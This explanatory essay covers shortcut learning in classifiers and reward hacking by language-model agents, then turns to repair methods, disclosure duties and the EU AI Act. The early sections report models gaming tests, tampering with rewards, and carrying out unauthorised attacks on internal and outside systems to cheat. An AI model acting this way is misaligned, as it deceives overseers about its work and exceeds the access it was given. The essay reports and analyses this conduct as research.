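But a model can be aware that it is taking a shortcut without being aware that this is wrong. DeepSeek described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Sonnet questioned it in 34.7% of its runs and submitted the result anyway, which is much stronger evidence of a knowing violation. Rogero cites another benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The benchmark's creator takes this as a sign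 that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

In an additional experiment, Prasad and colleagues told agents, while working, to label each attempt as valid or not and to justify the label, but this didn't help either. Among runs with at least one logged attempt, 40 out of 71 involved reward hacking, compared with 35 out of 63 without this step.

Some cases remain ambiguous even when the model's reasoning is available. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace an outdated setting in a program, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. The model followed the test and explained that this preserved compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. When NIST, the American standards institute, looks for cheating in evaluations, it does not try to determine what the model understood,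 and its definition of cheating covers more than violations of explicit rules.

### When the developer gives permission

A developer can also tell a model that the exploit is acceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what happens when a model learns to cheat on coding tasks during training. The main result, according to Rogero, was that other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research, increased drastically. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

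The researchers then used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment*, this reduced the other bad behaviour by roughly 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that the technique works by changing the link the model learns between prompts and behaviour. If the prompt asks for a working program and training rewards a fake one, the model learns to ignore what people ask for, and this could carry over to other requests. If the prompt permits the fake, the rewarded behaviour is consistent with the request, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore requests. This explanation is plausible, though Rogero says that researchers still poorly understand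 why the technique works.

Experiments on smaller models support parts of this explanation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model only on examples of reward hacking. When the training prompts included an instruction to hack, the model later hacked less and produced more correct solutions than when they didn't. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the meaning of the instruction seems to matter. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models used an exploit almost every time when the training prompt included a hint about it, and almost never once the researchers removed the hint.

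The exploit and the reward can be identical with and without permission. The added sentence changes only whether the exploit goes against the developer's wishes, yet that affects how the model behaves on other tasks. A language model can therefore learn from whether a shortcut is legitimate, whereas the earlier classifiers had no input indicating whether a cue was acceptable. Permission doesn't make the exploit useful, because the program still doesn't work.

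### Choosing a tool for the wrong reason

An instruction can also become a misleading cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which running code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each experiment, they added one cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a web index entry. One cue was a harmless instruction to put the final answer between two markers.

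They then added the same cue to maths problems, where searching is pointless:

| Cue | Advanced maths: searches without / with cue | School maths: searches without / with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | 2.7% / 22.6% | 0.9% / 40.1% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% / 9.5% | 1.2% / 21.3% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% / 23.4% | 0.0% / 9.5% |

Nobody had told the agent not to search, so it broke no rule. In the training data, the kind of question and the added cue predicted almost equally well when a search would help. Testing only the final answers would also have revealed little in some cases. With the web index tag, the agent's search rate on the school problems was 39 percentage points higher, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower.

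The effect depended on the agent as well as the data. Comparable cues for running code produced little unnecessary code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think the agent had no successful habit of running code for the cue to trigger, because it improved at factual questions during training but not at maths. The study compared only two tasks, so competence is hard to separate from other differences between them. It also used only one model and one training run per condition.

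The cues stopped having an effect once the researchers penalised every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary. Until then, nothing in the reward had discouraged needless searches. As in the stars and moons example, the intent had been left unstated, whereas in ImpossibleBench the developers had stated it.

### Blaming the model or the reward

The case for blaming the model is that the user has stated the intent, which the earlier classifiers were never given. GPT-5 evidently could follow the rule in ImpossibleBench, because it did so 99% of the time in one setting. A task is hardly underspecified when the prompt describes the conflict, specifies which side takes priority and includes an instruction to stop.

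The case for blaming the reward is that an instruction influences a model only as far as training has made following it pay off. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 30% of the time. An exploit always passes, but a monitor catches 65% of exploits and gives them a score of zero. That is the highest detection rate that Zhong and colleagues report for the SWE-bench tasks. The average rewards are then:

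$$\text{honest: } 0.30 \qquad\qquad \text{exploit: } 1 - 0.65 = 0.35$$

Training would still favour the exploit, because forbidding it in the prompt doesn't change the score for either the exploit or the intended behaviour unless the grader checks for compliance. As in the earlier conflict case, the intended behaviour doesn't score best.

There is direct evidence that rewards can have this effect. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but it behaved well where there was no clear grader. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which o3 learned what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm rewarded. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured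 what the grader rewarded, increasingly so as training went on. Gui likewise attributes the search for existing fixes to training environments that leaked the answers, calling it a "learned shortcut". That is a reasonable guess, but Gui didn't observe the training, and the models could also have learned how such benchmarks work from text about them.

I think both readings are right, because one describes what the agent did and the other explains why. The SNLI classifiers could be defended fairly completely by pointing to their low training loss. The agents in ImpossibleBench also had a written instruction, and breaking it is still a violation even if it earns a high reward. But the reward explains why they broke it, and it makes the developers who rewarded something else responsible, rather than the user, who stated the task clearly.

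Developers can also continue training a model after they discover the problem. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months of training before a crash in July 2026 revealed the behavior. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued the training. Days later the models found another way to use the same system, and they soon attacked outside companies, apparently to cheat on their tests.

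## What repairs reveal and who has to make them

Researchers who try to repair classifiers have had much the same trouble as OpenAI, and have measured it more carefully.

In the stars and moons problem, a change to the network, the pictures or the task would each have worked, so the place where a repair succeeds doesn't show where the fault lay. What the developer had to know to make the repair is more informative. If a repair works only once somebody has supplied part of the intended rule, that part was probably missing from the original data and objective. If a change to the learner works without such help, the learner was probably at fault.

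### Editing the examples

Some repairs change only the test. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts, often a dataset's own makers, edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct label. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to give the same answer before and after the edit. Across ten language datasets, models did worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases.

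Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied the same idea to training in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. A small network trained on the original reviews got 79.3% right on original test reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. After training on both versions, it got 81.5% on the originals and 92.0% on the revisions. It also relied less on mentions of a film's genre, because the workers had reversed the verdict without changing the genre.

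The data seems to be at fault, since the training method stayed the same and adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI also worked. But besides adding data, the workers supplied the information that genre doesn't determine sentiment each time they left the genre in place.

They could only do this for the features they thought of. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on edited SNLI examples generalised no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary ones. This is probably because people make the same few kinds of edit repeatedly, so a model can learn to use the features they edit and neglect equally legitimate ones they don't (Joshi and He, 2021). Balancing every combination of features wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would remove the signal along with the shortcuts.

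### Training on the worst group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) left the examples alone and changed the objective. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, they made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The training set has 4,795 pictures in four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
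| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these pictures right, and gets every picture in the two small groups wrong. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land hardly matter. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

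Here $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in it. In the results below, the average weights the groups as in the training set:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, extra emphasis on small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

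The best result needed a change to the learner as well as the new objective. A large network can memorise 56 pictures, which leaves no group with a high training loss for group DRO to reduce. The penalty makes memorising harder, but with ordinary training it made performance on the worst group much worse.

The repair also lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points. The bird's body nearly always determines the label, so a perfect bird-watcher could ignore the background without losing accuracy. But a network that can't yet recognise every bird is less accurate without the background, so using it was correct by the measure its developers had chosen.

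Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. For Waterbirds, someone had to decide that the background shouldn't count and then record the background of all 4,795 pictures. These labels seem to matter more than the particular training objective. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got results comparable to group DRO's with methods as simple as discarding examples until all groups were the same size, which leaves 224 pictures in Waterbirds. They also found group labels more useful for choosing between trained models than for training them.

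### Dividing the data into environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' alternative to ordinary training, needs less detailed information, only a record of each example's environment. In its practical form, IRM minimises

$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(f) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot f)\big\|^2_{\,w=1} \Big)$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The second term is zero when scaling the model's output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. If a cue is more reliable in one environment than in another, no single scale suits both, and the model pays a penalty for using it.

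Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict only 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
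| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, colour removed by hand | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This is a conflict case because colour was the better cue in training. IRM recovered most of the lost accuracy, but someone who knew colour was irrelevant could do better by deleting it.

The division into environments determines which cue the learner drops. If someone instead divided the same training digits so that colour was equally reliable in both parts and shape was not, IRM would penalise shape and keep colour. The pictures and labels would be identical in both cases, so the preference for shape must come from whoever divided them.

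Two environments are often too few. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. They also show that, in nonlinear models, it can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, in which case ordinary training does well anyway.

### When ordinary training catches up

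Each new method beat ordinary training in the paper that introduced it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, to compare the methods on equal terms. Each dataset has several environments, and one consists of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and the same tuning effort, then tested it on an environment absent from training. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

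Some of IRM's earlier advantage on the coloured digits, which are among the seven datasets, came from choosing its settings with data from the test environment. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the training environments, IRM and ordinary training both averaged about 52%. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM rose to about 68% and ordinary training to about 58%. So IRM could find the intended rule, but only someone who had seen how the colours would change could tell which settings had found it.

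DomainBed's results undermine the claim that a better training principle would have prevented most shortcuts, at least for the principles tested. They are sometimes taken to vindicate ordinary training as well, but matching the alternatives doesn't show that ordinary training works well if all of them lose a lot of accuracy in new environments.

Repairing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. City cars usually appear on city streets beside objects such as a fire hydrant, and country cars usually appear in the country beside objects such as a cow. A network trained in the standard way lost about 15 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading, about 11 when only the object was, and nearly 70 when both were.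 Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut tended to increase reliance on the other, including methods that had group labels for only one of them.

We would expect this if the repair depends mostly on the labels. A label for the background lets training penalize reliance on the background, but it contains no information about the hydrant, so the hydrant becomes the best cue left. The same study found that many ImageNet models use a watermark that is common on pictures of cartons and that nobody had thought to label.

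The benchmarks used to test repairs have problems too. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another. They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark: ordinary training fails on it, it separates good methods from bad ones, and it agrees with other benchmarks of the same kind. Some popular benchmarks didn't meet these requirements, so a developer can't safely pick a repair from a leaderboard. Bell and colleagues suggest using the benchmark most similar to one's own problem, which requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

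### Eight pictures to learn from

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 pictures, and the smallest groups in medical datasets may have fewer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five repairs on data with such small groups. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which were used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Each group in which the shortcut fails had eight training images and two validation images.

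The uncorrected models did very well on the usual validation check. One was trained to detect cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. It scored 99% on validation images but only 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from every group.

The table compares three of the repairs. The first number in each cell is the average accuracy across the four groups, and the second is the accuracy in the worst group:

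| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Cancer (slide colour), two small groups | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
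| Cancer (slide colour), one small group | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. Here that set usually had 32 images, and the network had already memorised most or all of them, so there was little left to correct. DFR did better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. Its inventors recommend using images that the network hasn't trained on, but Delzer and Bender had no spare images. They also applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, though developers normally use it from the start of training. Both methods might do better in other settings.

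Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the highest group average in six of the study's nine settings. It uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. Bender helped develop CFKD, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the result.

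CFKD needs no group labels, but it does need the teacher, which in practice would be a human expert. In the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data in which the shortcut did not predict the label. It judged about four altered pictures for every original, so CFKD, the most successful repair, was also the one that received thousands of judgements about the intended answer.

If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One lucky guess raises the average across four groups by 12.5 points, more than the gap between many of the methods. With so few images, developers have trouble telling whether a repair has worked, even if they know exactly which shortcut they are trying to remove.

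### Repairs without group labels

Because group labels are expensive, many researchers have tried to do without them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those. On average this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, but it still used group labels on a validation set to choose the settings. The method also assumes that the first model's errors are examples that ordinary training neglects. If they are mostly mislabelled pictures, the second model will be trained with extra weight on wrong labels.

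When two cues fit equally well, no method can reliably pick the intended one without outside information. In the stars and moons example, a developer who wants the model to use shape and one who wants it to use position would supply the same pictures and labels, so no automatic procedure can reliably satisfy both. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove more broadly in *ZIN* that without a division into environments or other added information, it is generally impossible to learn which features are invariant.

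The argument doesn't cover waste, where the core cue predicts the labels better than the shortcut does. Puli and colleagues' remedy trains for equal margins on all examples. It doesn't need a list of forbidden cues, but it does need a task in which something visible in the input fully determines the label. If such a repair raises accuracy on a test set drawn from the training distribution, the learner was at fault.

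Another option is an automatic discovery tool such as spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by which parts of them influenced the classifier. In principle, it should separate pictures judged by their watermark from pictures judged by the mouth. Delzer and Bender got usable labels from it in only five of their nine settings, and mostly by drawing the clusters by hand. In one set of slides, it picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images. With the hair pictures, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

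These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted, in which case the tool worked but the study had no labels to confirm it. Either way, SpRAy only produces clusters, and a person has to inspect them and decide which ones reflect a bad reason for the answer.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to make this decision. In UNMASK, the model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, each written as a short piece of code. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, and edited examples show which ones the classifier uses. The remaining patterns are used as group labels for DFR.

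This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. On a collection of online comments, it matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that DFR achieves with hand-made labels for demographic groups. Removing the suspected patterns didn't help in a sentiment task where the tests found none being exploited, which is a useful check on the method.

UNMASK saves labour, but the intent now comes from the language model's assumptions about what the task requires. Those assumptions are probably good for natural language inference and toxic comments, which many people have written about. The model's training data may even include discussions of the negation cue in MNLI. The assumptions would be less reliable for a hospital's private records, where only the staff know that asthma patients go straight to intensive care.

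### Cause, detection and disclosure

If repairs need someone to supply the intent, it matters who that should be. Causing a gap between a score and a claim, being able to detect it and having a duty to disclose it are separate matters, and they often fall to different people:

| | Can cause the gap by | Can best detect | Should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset builders | collecting or labelling examples in a way that creates cues | cues that predict the label from part of the input | the collection process, the results of such checks, and unsuitable uses |
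| Model developers | pooling unlike sources, or rewarding only the average score | which cues their model uses | results for each group and source, and known failures |
| Those who publish claims from scores | naming a broader ability than the test covers | a mismatch between the claim and the test | what the score does not support |
| Deployers | using the model for a new purpose or population | errors among their own users or patients | failures, to the developer and the people affected |

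The crowd workers who wrote "nobody" in their contradictions caused the cue most directly, but they had followed the instructions and owed no explanation. The dataset's makers designed the procedure and could have trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Blaming them for not doing so in 2015 is a little harsh, because few people thought of it then. After 2018, when two groups had published the test and it took minutes to run, releasing a new NLI dataset without running it was negligent.

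MNLI shows that one party's disclosure of a flaw doesn't relieve others of responsibility. Its makers reported the negation cue from the start, so anyone who later cited an MNLI score as evidence of language understanding could have known about it. That person is responsible for the claim, even if they caused neither the cue nor the model's use of it.

In the pneumonia case, no one was at fault for one hospital having more pneumonia patients. The developers who pooled the X-rays could detect the problem by scoring the classifier on each hospital's images separately, as Zech and colleagues did. They couldn't know how it would perform at a hospital whose images they had never seen. Only that hospital can check, and the developers need to tell it that checking is necessary.

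A reasonable rule is that anyone who makes a claim for others to rely on must disclose the limits they know about and those they could have found with little effort. Under this rule, annotators have little responsibility and developers who sell systems have a lot. Deployers have some too, because they are sometimes the only people with the relevant facts, such as how a particular hospital treats asthma, which a developer can't be expected to guess.

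### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers have proposed standard documents for these disclosures. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for dataset builders to answer, including why they made the dataset, how they collected and labelled it, and which tasks it should not be used for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar document for model developers, which states the model's intended and out-of-scope uses and gives separate results for relevant groups instead of a single average.

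A model card for the pooled pneumonia classifier would have had to report the two hospitals separately, but only if its authors recognized hospitals as relevant groups, which the format can't ensure. Datasheets have a similar weakness. Bowman and colleagues published SNLI's instructions, including the example about the dogs, in their original paper. Most of what a datasheet would have contained about the collection process was therefore public for about three years before anyone showed how that process had affected the labels. Datasheets would be more useful if they also included a model's score with part of the input missing.

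Both documents are professional norms that people follow unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often. The sections they most often left empty included those on limitations and evaluation, which matter most for shortcuts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

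The European Union's AI Act turns some of these norms into law for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding on loans, as well as AI safety components in products, such as those used in robot-assisted surgery. The main duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

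Most of these duties depend on the system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". A high score on a same-distribution test is only evidence of performance in this sense. A provider who advertises more than the system was tested for raises the legal standard the system has to meet.

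The data rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page fit several of the cases above quite closely. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". In the asthma case, they would have had to write that they were using deaths under usual care to measure the danger of being sent home, and a doctor reading this might have objected. The data must also be representative enough for the intended purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, reflect the particular places and settings where people will use the system. Providers must also look for biases, but only those likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, so that clause doesn't cover a shortcut that only makes a product worse.

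According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must disclose the accuracy the provider found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must include results for particular groups "when appropriate", which leaves providers some discretion. Deployers must monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for its purpose, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

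A provider could try to limit its responsibility by defining the purpose very narrowly, such as detecting pneumonia at two named hospitals. That would at least be honest, and it would warn off a buyer in Indiana. But if the provider could reasonably foresee other uses, it would still have to disclose any known or foreseeable risks they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU amended the Act in July to postpone them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards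 that providers would use to comply. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The same law makes one kind of repair easier. To check whether a model fails for a particular ethnic group, developers need to know who belongs to it, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this information to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council have extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, when strictly necessary. They intended the permission to apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare.

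A classifier for chest X-rays would probably count as a regulated product, so its provider has until August 2028 to comply. Until then, a European hospital that wants to know how such a classifier performs on patients like its own will have to rely on medical-device rules, its contract with the seller or its own tests.
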